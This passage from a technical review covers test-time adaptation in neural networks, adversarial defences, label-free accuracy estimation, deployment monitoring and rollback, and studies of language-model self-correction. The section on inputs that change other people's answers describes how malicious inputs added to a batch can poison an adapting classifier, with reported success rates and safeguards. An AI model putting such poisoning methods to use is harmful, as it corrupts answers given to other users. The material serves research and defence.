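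Five of the defences used networks that were already robust. None improved on the undefended network, and four made it worse, by 1.0 to 5.5 percentage points. The other four defences started with networks that had little or no robustness. One of these, adaptive denoising purification, gave its network substantial protection but took 176 times as long to answer. The adversarially trained networks in the table were more accurate under attack and did not have this delay.

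Anti-adversaries, the defence with the highest claimed accuracy, changes each picture to make the network more confident in the answer it already favours. This almost never changes the answer, so it rarely corrects a mistake. But it makes the network so confident everywhere that attacks that rely on confidence get little useful information. When Croce and colleagues used an attack that needs only the predicted labels, accuracy was the same with and without the defence.

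A more favourable result came from AID-purifier, which raised accuracy under attack from 10.5% to 29.1% on pictures of house numbers, although a longer attack reduced this to 25.0%. Standard adversarial training could have reached more than 40% on the same pictures.

These tests measured how well each defence handled an altered picture. None of the nine defences carries over what it learns from one input to later ones, so the results provide little evidence about Goodfellow's idea of a network that changes unpredictably over time. Croce and colleagues still considered adaptive defences promising. They noted that adapting during use had already helped with natural changes such as blur and noise, and that a defence that can alter its inputs or weights has options that a fixed network lacks. The extra computing could also become an advantage if it forced attackers to do still more. They recommended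 reporting any gain together with the amount of computing it requires.

### Defences with better results

Chen and colleagues found one method that resisted their attacks. After receiving a batch of pictures, the defender trains a new network from scratch with adversarial training, using new random choices. The attacker knows the procedure but cannot know these choices in advance. They trained ten networks this way, made pictures that fooled those networks, and tested the pictures on an eleventh. On CIFAR-10, the new network classified 54.1% correctly under the most damaging attack they tried, compared with 45.3% for a fixed network whose weights the attacker knew.

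This supports Goodfellow's idea that an attacker's knowledge can go out of date. The benefit comes from replacing the weights the attacker has studied, so the new network doesn't need to learn anything from the batch. However, training a network from scratch for every batch would take far too much computation for most uses. If the defender kept the new network for longer, an attacker could start searching for its mistakes again.

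A later defence avoids the added cost by making its change only once, before use. Singh, Sabanayagam and colleagues (2023), in *Robust Feature Inference*, look for directions in a network's feature space that are useful for classification and hard for an attacker to exploit. For each class $c$, they score a direction $u_i$ by

$$s_c(u_i) = \lambda_i\,(\beta_c^\top u_i)^2$$

where $\lambda_i$ measures how much the features of the training pictures vary in that direction, and $\beta_c^\top u_i$ is how strongly the direction affects the class score. They keep the highest-scoring directions for every class and remove the influence of the rest from the final layer.

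Suppose one direction has a variation of 9 and an effect of 1, giving it a score of 9. Another has a variation of 0.25 and an effect of 2, giving it a score of 1. Normal pictures differ little along the second direction, but moving the features along it changes the class score twice as much as moving them the same distance along the first. Removing the second direction therefore reduces accuracy only slightly and takes away a useful means of attack.

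Singh and colleagues report consistent improvements over the original networks on four image collections, under both adaptive attacks and attacks transferred from other networks. Their theoretical justification applies only to a simplified model, not to deep networks in general. The altered network takes no longer to answer than the original, but it does not change during use, so an attacker who finds a mistake can repeat it.

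RobustBench cannot show whether adaptive defences have improved in the meantime. It excludes networks that run an optimisation during use, because its standard attacks may give unreliable results for them.

### Inputs that change other people's answers

A network that learns from its inputs gives attackers a chance to influence what it learns. A fixed network classifies each picture separately, so an attacker's picture can't affect the answer for anyone else's. But when a network recomputes its normalisation statistics from a batch, every picture in that batch affects the answers for all the others.

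In the earlier example with one number per picture, cats lie around −2 and dogs around +2, and the network subtracts the batch average. Suppose a batch contains 95 cats, 95 dogs and ten inputs from an attacker, each with a value of 60. The attacker's inputs raise the average from 0 to 3. Subtracting 3 moves the dogs to around −1, so the network labels about 98% of them as cats, although nobody has altered the dog pictures.

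In *Uncovering Adversarial Risks of Test-Time Adaptation*, Wu, Jia and colleagues (2023) tested six adaptation methods, including TENT, for this danger. They used corrupted pictures in batches of 200. In each trial, they randomly chose one unaltered picture and a label for it, then tried to make the network give it that label by adding malicious inputs to the batch.

| Data | Malicious inputs in a batch of 200 | Trials in which the attack succeeded |
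|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 10 | 23–26% |
| CIFAR-10 | 40 | 83–93% |
| CIFAR-100 | 20 | 72–94% |
| ImageNet | 5 | 58–81% |
| ImageNet | 10 | 93–99% |

The attacks were designed only to disturb the normalisation statistics, but they also worked against methods that train some of the weights. An attacker could also raise the error rate on all the other inputs in a batch, with results reported for three of the six methods. With 20 malicious inputs per batch, the error rates of these three methods on the remaining ImageNet pictures rose from 43–48% to 70–79%.

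Checking for strange pictures would not reliably prevent the attack. On ImageNet, 32 malicious inputs per batch succeeded nearly every time with pixel changes of at most 8/255, which are almost invisible. On CIFAR-10, the attacker could change the chosen answer in more than 75% of trials while reducing accuracy on the other pictures by only about 2%, so the attack might not show up in the network's overall performance.

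These results assume an attacker who knows the network's weights just before the update and can see every other picture in the batch. Wu, Jia and colleagues give a malicious insider as an example and acknowledge that most attackers would struggle to get this information.

They tested several safeguards. Starting with an adversarially trained network greatly reduced the success of attacks with eight malicious inputs, but 32 still succeeded in more than 70% of trials. Another safeguard mixes the average from the batch with the one stored during training:

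$$\bar{\mu} = \tau\mu_s + (1-\tau)\mu_t$$

Here $\mu_s$ is the stored average, $\mu_t$ is the batch average, and $\tau$ is the weight given to the stored average. The safeguard mixes the variances (the squares of the standard deviations) in the same way. With $\tau$ at 0.6, the attack on the cats and dogs moves the average by 1.2 instead of 3. The dogs' values are then around 0.8, and the network classifies most of the dogs correctly.

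The same safeguard limits useful adaptation. If a new camera adds 3 to every number, the network again subtracts only 1.2. The cats end up around −0.2, and the network misclassifies about 34% of them as dogs. Real networks may lose less accuracy. On ImageNet, Wu, Jia and colleagues found that accuracy on corrupted pictures began to fall only when $\tau$ was above 0.6. With $\tau$ at 0.6, 20 malicious inputs succeeded in about 20% of trials against an adversarially trained network. Using only the stored statistics in the last few normalisation layers reduced the success rate further, but attacks with more malicious inputs could still succeed.

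### Attackers with less access

Later studies gave the attacker less information. In *Test-Time Poisoning Attacks Against Test-Time Adaptation Models* (2023), the attacker prepares inputs on a substitute network and then sends them to the real one. These inputs greatly reduced the accuracy of four adaptation methods. The study compared four safeguards: adversarial training, fewer colour levels, JPEG compression, and random resizing. Adversarial training could prevent the damage, but it affected the network's normal performance and made training require more computation. The networks always recovered eventually, but according to the study, even a temporary loss of accuracy could be enough to cause an accident.

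*On the Adversarial Risk of Test Time Adaptation* (2024) argues that a realistic test should also prevent the attacker from seeing the current weights and other users' inputs. Outsiders normally can't see either when a company runs the network on its own servers, and the weights change with every query. The paper proposes a test in which the attacker has to send malicious inputs while the network is adapting. This attacker faces the uncertainty that Goodfellow hoped a changing model would create, but can also influence how the model changes.

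How long the damage lasts depends on whether the system keeps its updates. DENT starts each batch from the original weights, so a malicious input can affect only the batch it arrives in. For the same reason, the network cannot build on what it learned from earlier batches. A system that keeps its updates can improve over time, but it can also carry the effects of an attack into later answers.

Sharing updates can spread the damage. *FedPoisonTTP* (2025) studies networks that adapt separately for different users and regularly combine their updates. An attacker with full access to the weights did the most damage, but such access is unrealistic, so the study treats this result as an upper limit. An attacker with neither the current weights nor the other users' inputs could still reduce accuracy. Combining the updates more often made both attacks more harmful.

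## Judging without labels whether accuracy has fallen or an update has helped

When a deployed network updates itself, its operator needs to know whether each update made it better or worse. The network's own outputs are poor evidence, because the update was often designed to change them. *A Survey on Self-Improving Test-Time Intelligence* (Niu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) lists entropy, confidence and the network's provisional labels among the signals that deployed models learn from. TENT, for example, updates a network to lower the entropy of its predictions, so low entropy afterwards shows only that the method worked as designed, and even a collapsed network can have low entropy.

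A useful check needs evidence that the update could not alter, such as stored labelled examples, other networks or a few new labels.

### Counting the answers above a threshold

One way to estimate accuracy without labels is to average the network's confidence over its answers. If the average is 85%, the estimated accuracy is also 85%. This works only if the network is calibrated on the new inputs, and a distribution shift often makes calibration worse.

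Garg, Balakrishnan and colleagues (2022), in *Leveraging Unlabeled Data to Predict Out-of-Distribution Performance*, use a threshold instead. They choose a threshold $t$ so that the share of labelled validation inputs above it equals the network's accuracy on those inputs. The share of new inputs above the same threshold is then the estimate:

$$P_{\text{val}}(s(x) > t) = \text{accuracy}_{\text{val}}, \qquad \text{estimate} = P_{\text{new}}(s(x) > t)$$

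Here $s(x)$ is the confidence, or another score that is high when the network is certain. Suppose a network has 90% accuracy on 1,000 validation inputs, and 900 of the 1,000 have a confidence above 0.62. If 3,600 of 5,000 new inputs have a confidence above 0.62, the estimated accuracy is 72%, a fall of 18 percentage points.

The network may, for example, get 50 of the 900 inputs above the threshold wrong and 50 of the 100 below it right. These two groups cancel out in the accuracy estimate, and the method assumes that they will still cancel out on the new inputs.

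Garg and colleagues compared the estimates with the true accuracy on many collections. The table gives the average difference in percentage points. The method in the third column estimates the error rate as the share of inputs on which two networks disagree.

| Type of shift | Average confidence | Disagreement | Threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, corrupted pictures | 11.9 | 6.6 | 3.9 |
| ImageNet, natural changes | 6.0 | 6.2 | 0.8 |
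| Living things, familiar varieties | 10.5 | 9.9 | 4.2 |
| Living things, new varieties | 26.1 | 23.5 | 11.4 |

The threshold method was the most accurate in all four rows. But its average error on new varieties of known classes was 11 points, so it could not reliably detect a five-point fall in accuracy on them. It also fails against attacks that cause wrong answers with high confidence, because it would count those answers as correct.

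An update makes the old confidence threshold invalid. If TENT raises the network's confidence in every answer without changing any answers, confidence will exceed the threshold on more inputs and the accuracy estimate will rise, although accuracy has stayed the same. The operator therefore has to run the updated network on the stored validation examples and choose a new threshold.

### Why no method works for every shift

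Garg and colleagues proved that no method can estimate accuracy from unlabelled data, however much there is, for every kind of shift.

Suppose a classifier answers "cat" for animals with pointed ears and "dog" for all others. In the validation data, half of the animals are cats. Pointed ears occur in 90% of the cats and 30% of the dogs, so the classifier is right 80% of the time. In the new data, the share of animals with pointed ears has risen from 60% to 84%. There are at least two possible explanations:

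- There are more cats, but cats and dogs look the same as before. Cats must then make up 90% of the animals, and the classifier's accuracy has risen to 88%.
- Animals with pointed ears have become more common, but the same share of them are cats as before (75%). Accuracy has then fallen to 77%.

Researchers call the first case label shift and the second covariate shift. The unlabelled data are identical in both, so any method must give the same estimate for both and be wrong in at least one.

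An operator who knows which kind of shift has occurred can calculate the classifier's accuracy. Garg and colleagues showed that without an assumption about the shift, estimating the accuracy of an arbitrary classifier is as hard as finding the best classifier for the new data. If the new inputs could have either of two sets of labels, a classifier that matches one set would be accurate if that set were correct and inaccurate if the other were.

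### Agreement between networks

Other networks can provide evidence that is unaffected by an update. However, using their rate of disagreement as the error rate gives too low a figure if they make the same mistakes. *Agreement-on-the-Line* (Baek, Jiang and colleagues, 2022) reports a pattern that helps correct this underestimate.

They compared hundreds of networks on more than 20 shifts. For many shifts, a network's accuracy on the new data followed closely from its accuracy on familiar data:

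$$\Phi^{-1}(\text{accuracy}_{\text{new}}) = a\,\Phi^{-1}(\text{accuracy}_{\text{familiar}}) + b$$

The function $\Phi^{-1}$, the inverse of the bell curve's cumulative distribution, stretches values near 0 and 1 so that the relationship becomes a straight line. Finding $a$ and $b$ this way would require labels for the new data. But Baek and colleagues found that the agreement between pairs of networks followed almost the same line, and measuring agreement requires no labels.

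For CIFAR-10 pictures with added fog, the line fitted to the agreement between networks has $a = 0.870$ and $b = -0.239$. It predicts 88.3% accuracy in fog for a network with 95% accuracy on ordinary pictures. The line fitted to the true accuracies gives 87.4%.

Baek and colleagues also developed a version that uses each network's agreement with the others. Its accuracy estimates were off by an average of 1.5 points on foggy pictures, compared with 1.8 for the threshold method. On a newly collected set of ImageNet test pictures, the threshold method did better, with an error of 1.1 points compared with 2.1.

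The main advantage of using agreement is that a developer can check whether the pairs of networks lie close to a line. They did not lie close to one for scans of cancer tissue, where the estimates were off by 5.5 points on average. The check is based on observation rather than proof, and it would miss a swap of class names, which changes the networks' accuracy but not their agreement.

The method needs at least three networks, but they can be saved versions from a single training run. With these, its accuracy estimates were off by an average of 2.2 points on a new CIFAR-10 test set and 3.6 on the new ImageNet test set. In a system that updates itself, the comparison networks should probably stay fixed, because copies that adapt to the same inputs could learn the same mistakes and keep agreeing.

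### Three independent sources of evidence

Agreement can reveal accuracy exactly under a strong assumption about independence. Steinhardt and Liang (2016), in *Unsupervised Risk Estimation Using Only Conditional Independence Structure*, assume that each input has three parts that are independent once the class is known, such as the picture, sound and caption of a video. Among videos of dogs, those with a misleading picture must be no more likely than the others to have a misleading sound.

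Take three classifiers, one for each part, that choose between two classes and are equally accurate on both. If two of them have accuracies $a_1$ and $a_2$, they agree when both are right or both are wrong. Their rate of agreement $A_{12}$ therefore satisfies

$$2A_{12} - 1 = (2a_1 - 1)(2a_2 - 1)$$

Three pairs give three equations for the three unknown accuracies. Suppose classifiers 1 and 2 agree on 74% of inputs, 1 and 3 on 66%, and 2 and 3 on 62%. The left sides are then 0.48, 0.32 and 0.24, so

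$$(2a_1-1)^2 = \frac{0.48 \times 0.32}{0.24} = 0.64$$

and $a_1$ is 90%. The other two accuracies are 80% and 70%.

Accuracies of 10%, 20% and 30% would produce the same rates of agreement as 90%, 80% and 70%, because swapping the names of the two classes changes which answers are right without changing how often they agree. Steinhardt and Liang therefore report the lowest error consistent with the data, which is correct if the model makes fewer errors with the original class names than it would with the names swapped.

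The independence assumption is often unrealistic. If three classifiers are each 80% accurate but always make the same mistakes, they agree on everything and the formula gives an accuracy of 100%. Networks trained on the same photographs are likely to share many mistakes. Steinhardt and Liang's general method allows more than two classes, but the number of unlabelled inputs it needs grows roughly with the cube of the number of classes.

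### Alarms for continuous monitoring

Checking accuracy repeatedly raises the chance of a false alarm. If a test has a 5% chance of a false alarm on each fresh batch of data, running it every week gives a 93% chance of at least one false alarm in a year when nothing changes.

Podkopaev and Ramdas (2021), in *Tracking the risk of a deployed model and detecting harmful distribution shifts*, designed a test that limits the chance of ever raising a false alarm. It needs true labels for at least some of the new inputs, although these can arrive late. The test raises an alarm when

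$$L_t > U + \epsilon_{\text{tol}}$$

$U$ is an upper bound on the normal error rate, calculated from labelled examples before deployment. $L_t$ is a lower bound on the average error rate since deployment, and $\epsilon_{\text{tol}}$ is the increase the operator will tolerate. The lower bounds form a confidence sequence, so they all hold at once with a chosen probability. The operator can therefore check after every label without raising the overall chance of a false alarm above the limit.

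In one simulation, 1,000 labelled examples gave a margin of about 2.5 percentage points for $U$. With a similar margin, a measured error rate of 10% and a tolerance of five points, the alarm would sound only if $L_t$ exceeded 17.5%.

This test raises no alarm for harmless changes, unlike tests that detect any difference in the inputs. Podkopaev and Ramdas altered images of handwritten digits in several ways. Some alterations had little effect on the network's accuracy and raised no alarm, but moving the digits within the image consistently made the network less accurate, although people would have little trouble reading them.

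Averaging over the whole period since deployment can delay the alarm. Suppose a network's error rate is 10% for 1,000 inputs and then jumps to 30%. The overall average passes 17.5% only after another 600 inputs. If the jump comes after 10,000 inputs, it takes another 6,000. The statistical margin adds to the delay. *Sequential change detection via backward confidence sequences* (2023) treats the task as detecting a change at an unknown time, and gives an expected delay that is shorter for more harmful changes.

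### Monitoring a network that is adapting

*Monitoring Risks in Test-Time Adaptation* (Schirmer, Jazbec and colleagues, 2025) extends this test to networks whose weights change during use. If labels are available, the operator records the errors of whichever weights were in use at each step. The paper also presents a version that needs no labels for the new inputs.

Their method flags answers with low confidence. The error rate is the share of answers flagged, minus those flagged but right, plus those unflagged but wrong. Without labels, the operator knows only the share flagged. Schirmer and colleagues assume that, on average over time,

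$$\text{flagged but right}_{\text{new}} \;\le\; \text{flagged but right}_{\text{val}} + \text{unflagged but wrong}_{\text{new}}$$

The error rate is then at least the share of new answers that were flagged minus the share of validation answers that were flagged despite being correct. If these shares are 30% and 4%, the error rate is at least 26%. The alarm uses this lower bound, with a margin for chance.

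After every update, the system runs the new weights on 1,000 stored labelled examples and chooses the confidence threshold that best separates right answers from wrong ones.

On ImageNet pictures with heavy noise, the system raised an alarm within 25 steps for every adaptation method tested, and it raised none on ordinary ImageNet pictures. It also detected a collapse that Schirmer and colleagues caused by setting TENT's step size too high. It probably detected the collapse because of the stored examples. A collapsed network gets nearly all of them wrong, so the system sets a threshold that flags almost every answer.

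Checking the assumption requires labels for the new inputs. It held in most tests after a short initial period, but failed throughout for a fixed network under heavy noise. For methods that change only the final layer, confidence was not informative enough to trigger an alarm, even under severe shifts. Distance from the nearest class worked better.

Zhang, Cai and colleagues (2026), in *Prediction-Powered Risk Monitoring of Deployed Models for Detecting Harmful Distribution Shifts*, avoid such an assumption by combining a few true labels with many labels from another model. In its simplest form, their estimate is

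$$\hat{R} = \tilde{R}_{\text{unlabelled}} + \left(R_{\text{labelled}} - \tilde{R}_{\text{labelled}}\right)$$

where $R$ is the error rate according to the true labels and $\tilde{R}$ is the error rate according to the other model's labels. Suppose the other model's labels imply an error rate of 20% on the unlabelled inputs. On the labelled ones, they imply 21% but the true rate is 26%. The estimate is then 25%. A poor labelling model makes the estimate less precise, but does not bias it.

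In a test with increasingly noisy CIFAR-10 pictures, the system received one labelled and 15 unlabelled pictures at each step. The error rate passed the limit at step 600. The combined method raised an alarm at about step 760, compared with 800 for a method that used only the labelled pictures, so the unlabelled ones saved about 40 labels. Schirmer and colleagues' label-free method raised no alarm, but they had designed it mainly for networks that adapt, and the network in this test was fixed. Zhang and colleagues leave combining their method with test-time adaptation to future work.

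### Releasing an update and rolling it back

These alarms compare the current error rate with the rate before deployment. They do not show whether an update helped, because the old network might have done better or worse on the same new inputs. To find out, the operator has to keep the old network and compare the two:

1. Save the old weights where new inputs cannot change them.
2. Draw a random sample of recent inputs that the update did not use, including inputs that no detector flagged.
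3. Run both networks on the sample, and have people label it without seeing which network gave which answer.
4. Release the update only if it passes a rule chosen in advance.
5. Continue to label a small random sample after release, and restore the old weights if a sequential test raises an alarm.

The number of labels depends on the size of the fall that the operator wants to detect. Suppose the old network's error rate is known to be 10%, and the operator wants to catch an update that raises it to 15%. The operator accepts a 5% chance of rejecting an update that changed nothing and wants an 80% chance of catching the harmful one. A standard approximation gives

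$$n \approx \left(\frac{1.64\sqrt{p_0(1-p_0)} + 0.84\sqrt{p_1(1-p_1)}}{p_1 - p_0}\right)^2$$

With $p_0 = 0.10$ and $p_1 = 0.15$, this comes to about 250 labels. Because errors come in whole numbers, a practical rule needs slightly more. The operator could label 300 inputs and reject the update if the updated network gets 40 or more wrong. This rule would reject about 4% of updates that left the error rate at 10% and about 81% of those that raised it to 15%. At 30 seconds per input, the labelling would take two and a half hours.

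Detecting a fall of one point would take about 5,700 labels. A stricter calculation, which uses Hoeffding's inequality instead of the approximation, gives about 1,800 labels for the five-point fall. Podkopaev and Ramdas note that this inequality can be very loose when the losses vary little.

Comparing the old and new networks on the same inputs can reduce the number of labels needed. When the networks give the same answer, both are right or both are wrong, so labelling that input would not help show which is more accurate. Suppose they disagree on 33 of 300 inputs. People label only those 33 and find that the old network was right on 24 and the new one on nine. The new network's accuracy on the 300 inputs is therefore five percentage points lower. If the two networks were equally accurate in general, the chance of a result at least this favourable to the old one would be about 0.7%.

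However, these 33 labels show only the difference in accuracy between the two networks. The operator needs labels for the whole sample to notice if both have become less accurate. A sample of 300 is also too small to measure accuracy well on rare classes, since a class that makes up 1% of inputs will appear only about three times. The operator therefore needs a separate sample for any rare class that is important.

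An operator who applies the 300-label rule to every daily update will also reject a harmless one about every 25 days. Restoring the old weights after such a mistake does little harm if the update can be tested again on a new sample. If the old network has also become inaccurate, restoring it will not solve the problem, and the system may have to abstain more often until someone can retrain it.

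## Language models that correct errors and check their own answers

A language model writes text by repeatedly predicting the next token, which is a word or part of a word. Each prediction resembles a classifier's answer, since the network assigns a probability to every token in its vocabulary. But people use the same model for many tasks, so a weight update that corrects one answer can disturb many unrelated ones.

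People use "learning from mistakes" for three different things that a language model can do:

- Its developers can change the weights, which affects every later conversation.
- A program can store the correction outside the weights and look it up when it seems relevant. Transformer's *Teaching AI to learn*, an article from a news site about AI, gives the example of the chatbot Claude, which keeps facts about a user in a separate database.
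- The model can use feedback within one conversation. The correction is then part of the text that the model reads, and the next conversation starts without it.

### Training on errors as they arrive

Lin, Wang and colleagues (2022) studied error correction in *On Continual Model Refinement in Out-of-Distribution Data Streams*. They trained a small language model to answer questions by finding the answer in a passage, then gave it 100 batches of 64 questions. The share of questions from the collection it first trained on shrank by a tenth with each batch, and questions from other collections replaced them. After each batch, the model trained on the right answers to the questions it got wrong.

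| Method | Errors fixed immediately | Original collection, at the end | Earlier questions in the stream, at the end | New questions, as they arrived |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No updates | 0% | 80.3% | 36.1% | 35.4% |
| Training on the errors alone | 97.4% | 66.2% | 77.7% | 53.5% |
| Same, with important weights anchored | 97.5% | 68.6% | 85.7% | 53.7% |
| Same, with replay | 96.6% | 80.7% | 91.0% | 55.9% |

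The model that trained on errors alone got 46.5% of 6,400 questions wrong as they arrived, so it received about 3,000 corrections. Its score on the original collection fell by 14 percentage points, a case of catastrophic forgetting.

The replay method in the last row prevented this loss. It trains a temporary copy of the model on the new errors, tests the copy on 1,024 stored examples, and adds those with the highest loss to the real update. But even this model got 44% of new questions wrong, so a high rate of immediate fixes is weak evidence that a model will answer the next question correctly.

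### Storing a correction under a key

Hartvigsen, Sankaranarayanan and colleagues (2022), in *Aging with GRACE*, left the weights alone and stored each correction in a list attached to one layer of the network. Each entry has a key, a value and a radius:

1. When the model makes an error and someone supplies the right answer, the program records the numbers that enter the chosen layer. These are the key.
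2. It then finds a replacement for the layer's output that makes the model give the right answer. It does this with 100 steps of gradient descent, which change only the replacement. The result is the value.
3. For every later input, the program measures the distance from the numbers entering the layer to the nearest key. If the distance is less than that key's radius, it uses the stored value. Otherwise the layer works as before.

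In symbols, the output of layer $l$ is

$$h^l = \begin{cases} v_i & \text{if } d(h^{l-1}, k_i) < \epsilon_i \\ f^l(h^{l-1}) & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

where $k_i$ is the nearest key, $v_i$ its value, $\epsilon_i$ its radius and $f^l$ the original layer.

Suppose new keys start with a radius of 1, and an error is 1.5 away from an existing key. If the error has the same right answer as that key, the program expands the key's radius to 2, so that it covers both. If the answers differ, the program adds a new key and gives both keys a radius of 0.75, so that they don't overlap. An error more than 2 away gets its own key with a radius of 1.

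Hartvigsen and colleagues made 1,000 corrections to T5, a question-answering model with 60 million weights. The corrections needed only 137 keys because many of the questions had the same answer. They scored the model with F1, which here measures how well the words of an answer match those of the correct one. After all the corrections, the model scored 0.96 on the corrected questions, and its score on its original test questions fell from 0.72 to 0.69. Ordinary training on the same errors gave 0.82 on the corrected questions and 0.56 on the original test questions.

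The results were worse on other tasks. A model that sorted US Supreme Court cases by topic kept 82% accuracy on its corrections, but its accuracy on older cases fell from 99% to 81%. A model that wrote biographies needed 1,341 keys for 1,392 corrections, so its list mostly stored individual answers.

An operator can inspect the entries and delete a bad one, which is much harder after a change to the weights. The edited T5 took about 1.3 times as long to answer, and the delay did not increase as the list grew. But the method relies on distance between features, so it has the same weakness as detectors that rely on that distance. A question can lie close to a key and still need a different answer.

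The corrections also don't carry over to related facts. Hartvigsen and colleagues give the example of changing a model's answer about the latest US pandemic from swine flu to COVID. The model's answer about the second-to-last pandemic stays the same, although it should now be swine flu.

### Asking a model to reread its answer

Both methods need someone to notice the error and supply the right answer, so researchers have asked whether a language model can do this itself when told to review what it wrote.

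Huang, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Large Language Models Cannot Self-Correct Reasoning Yet*, found that the models of that time usually made their answers worse by reviewing them. On a sample of 200 school mathematics problems from the GSM8K collection, GPT-4's accuracy fell from 95.5% to 91.5% after one review and 89.0% after two. Earlier studies that reported gains had used the correct answers to decide when to stop reviewing. When Huang and colleagues did the same, GPT-4's accuracy rose to 97.5%, because the model was no longer asked to review answers that were already right.

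They also found that extra computation could help without any review. GPT-3.5 answered 76.7% of the problems correctly with one attempt and 88.2% when its most common answer from nine attempts was used. A method in which copies of the model criticised each other reached only 83.0% with nine responses.

Kumar, Zhuang and colleagues (2024), in *Training Language Models to Self-Correct via Reinforcement Learning*, tried to teach models self-correction before deployment. Training on examples of successful corrections did not work well. The models learned to leave their answers almost unchanged, or to correct the mistakes of the earlier model that produced the examples but not their own new ones.

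Their method, SCoRe, uses reinforcement learning, in which a model tries different answers and training makes the rewarded ones more likely. It has two stages. The first rewards a correct second answer while keeping the first answer close to what the original model would have written. The second stage rewards both answers and adds a bonus to the reward for the second:

$$b = \alpha\,(r_2 - r_1)$$

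Here $r_1$ and $r_2$ are 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one. If $\alpha$ is 2, the reward for the second answer is 3 if it corrects an error, 1 if it stays correct, 0 if it stays wrong and −2 if it replaces a correct answer with a wrong one. Without the bonus, a model could do equally well in training by improving its first answer and then repeating it.

| Model, on competition mathematics | First answer correct | Second answer correct | Repaired | Spoiled |
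|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 1.5 Flash | 52.6% | 41.4% | 4.6% | 15.8% |
| Same model after SCoRe | 60.0% | 64.4% | 5.8% | 1.4% |

The last two columns are shares of all problems. Reviewing improved mostly because the trained model changed fewer correct answers to wrong ones. It still corrected only about one in seven of its errors. An answer checker supplied the rewards, so training also requires known correct answers.

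### Why accurate models have less to gain

Zhang (2026), in *When Should LLMs Trust Their Own Revisions?*, compared the first and revised answers of 29 models with downloadable weights. Revising every answer lowered accuracy in 20 of 28 tests on yes-or-no questions about a passage, 10 of 28 on GSM8K, and 9 of 26 on whether a causal claim follows from given correlations. Zhang explains the net effect with a simple formula:

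$$\Delta = (1-a)\,R - a\,H$$

Here $a$ is the accuracy of the first answers, $R$ is the share of wrong answers that revision corrects, and $H$ is the share of correct answers that it makes wrong. On GSM8K, Llama-3.1-8B started at 17.4% accuracy, corrected 35.0% of its wrong answers and made 19.1% of its correct answers wrong, for a gain of about 25.5 points. With the same $R$ and $H$, a model that started at 90% would lose about 14 points. At 95%, revision raises accuracy only if $R$ is more than 19 times $H$.

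The errors that remain may also be harder to correct. *Which Answer Did the Seventeen-Year-Old Write?* (2026), a study of errors in six leading models, cites a finding by Li that weaker models correct a larger share of their own errors than stronger ones do.

Some apparent corrections only fix the format of an answer. *The Calibration Floor* (2026) reports that Hy3, a large model, gained eight points on 200 GSM8K problems when it revised its answers. But the final answer never changed when it was readable in both the first and revised replies, so the whole gain came from problems where at least one reply had no usable answer, perhaps because the model had reached its length limit. The paper treats this result as exploratory. Llama's 17.4% is surprisingly low for school mathematics, so part of its gain may have a similar cause.

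A system could also decide case by case whether to revise. Zhang trained a small model to make this decision from signals such as the confidence of the first answer. For one language model on the yes-or-no questions, accuracy was 80.8% without revision, 72.3% with revision every time, and 86.0% with selective revision. For another on the causal questions, revising every time raised accuracy from 56.1% to 83.7%, but selective revision produced none of this gain. Zhang calls these results exploratory because the surviving records can't rule out that the test questions influenced the choice of settings.

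### Answers that a model can check

Rereading works much better when checking an answer is easier than finding it. *When Does Intrinsic Self-Correction Help?* (Stav, Berlowitz and colleagues, 2026) includes a logic task called SAT, in which a model must make each variable true or false so that every condition in a list holds. Finding such an assignment can be very hard, but checking one only requires going through the list.

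| Model | SAT, first answer | SAT, after review | Expert multiple choice, first answer | Expert multiple choice, after review |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 75.6% | 93.6% | 11.0% | 13.5% |
| DeepSeek V3.1 | 78.6% | 92.7% | 13.5% | 20.0% |
| Gemini Pro | 97.0% | 100% | 34.2% | 35.4% |

The Gemini results are from Gemini 3 Pro Preview on SAT and the older Gemini 2.5 Pro on the expert questions. On SAT, the review changed at most 2.1% of any tested model's answers from right to wrong. On the expert questions, Claude Haiku 4.5 corrected 11.0% of its answers and changed 8.5% from right to wrong. Only 11.0% had been right at first, so it lost about three quarters of its correct answers. The small net gain was therefore the result of many changes in both directions, and many of the original correct answers may have been guesses.

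A model may also have the knowledge to correct an error and fail to use it. Tsui (2025), in *Self-Correction Bench*, inserted the same errors either into a user's message or into the model's own unfinished answer. He measured the difference as

$$1 - \frac{\text{accuracy after the model's own error}}{\text{accuracy after the user's error}}$$

Language models are less likely to reach the right answer after an error of their own than after a user's error. Tsui measured this "blind spot" as the percentage by which accuracy falls, so a model that is right 80% of the time after a user's error and 28% after its own has a blind spot of 65%. The average was 64.5% across 14 open models that had not been trained to reason at length, and adding the word "Wait" after the error reduced the blind spot by 89.3%. Tsui traced the problem to training data. The typical example in ordinary training collections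 contained no words such as "wait" or "however", which often introduce a correction, while the typical example in collections written by reasoning models contained dozens.

Most of these errors were artificial. When Tsui presented errors that models had actually made as the user's, the models caught only 4.3% to 10.8% of them. The effect is real, but removing it would leave most natural errors uncorrected.

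### Checking against an outside signal

Running a program can reveal an error that the model would miss when rereading the code. Badrinarayan and Parthasarathy (2026), in *Counterexamples as Feedback for Agent Self-Correction*, tested this with regular expressions, patterns that describe sets of strings. Asked to match "seven or more letters", a model might write a pattern that also accepts strings with other characters around the letters. A checker can return a counterexample such as "#abcdefg", which the pattern accepts but should reject.

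They gave 30 such tasks to Gemini 3 Flash Preview, with up to four attempts when it received feedback:

| Feedback after a failed attempt | Tasks solved |
|---|---|
| None, one attempt only | 5 |
| General request to correct the answer | 8 |
| Number of failed tests | 7 |
| Up to four counterexamples | 27 |

Showing the model where its pattern failed helped a lot, but telling it only that the pattern was wrong helped very little. However, the counterexamples came from the same 24 tests that decided whether a task was solved, so a model that used all four attempts could have seen half of the tests. In a longer run, the model solved all 30 tasks by this standard. Badrinarayan and Parthasarathy then searched for new counterexamples and allowed further repairs, and only 23 patterns passed the final check.

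The model also has to act on what the check finds. *Detecting and Correcting Reference Hallucinations in Commercial LLMs and Deep Research Agents* (2026) describes models that used a tool to test whether their cited web addresses worked. GPT-5.1 finished with 0.6% dead links. The smaller GPT-5-nano finished with 7.5%, because it kept proposing addresses the tool had already flagged, in some cases for up to 14 rounds. A working link shows that the page exists, but the page may still not support the claim.

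Incorrect feedback can do harm. In *Distillation, Self-Training, and the Fragility of Learned Chemical Reasoning* (2026), researchers told a chemistry model that its answer was wrong, whether or not it was. The model abandoned 22–32% of its correct answers and repaired only about 6% of its wrong ones. It had learned to change its answer when challenged, without getting much better at finding the right one. A system that updated its weights from such feedback could make the damage permanent.

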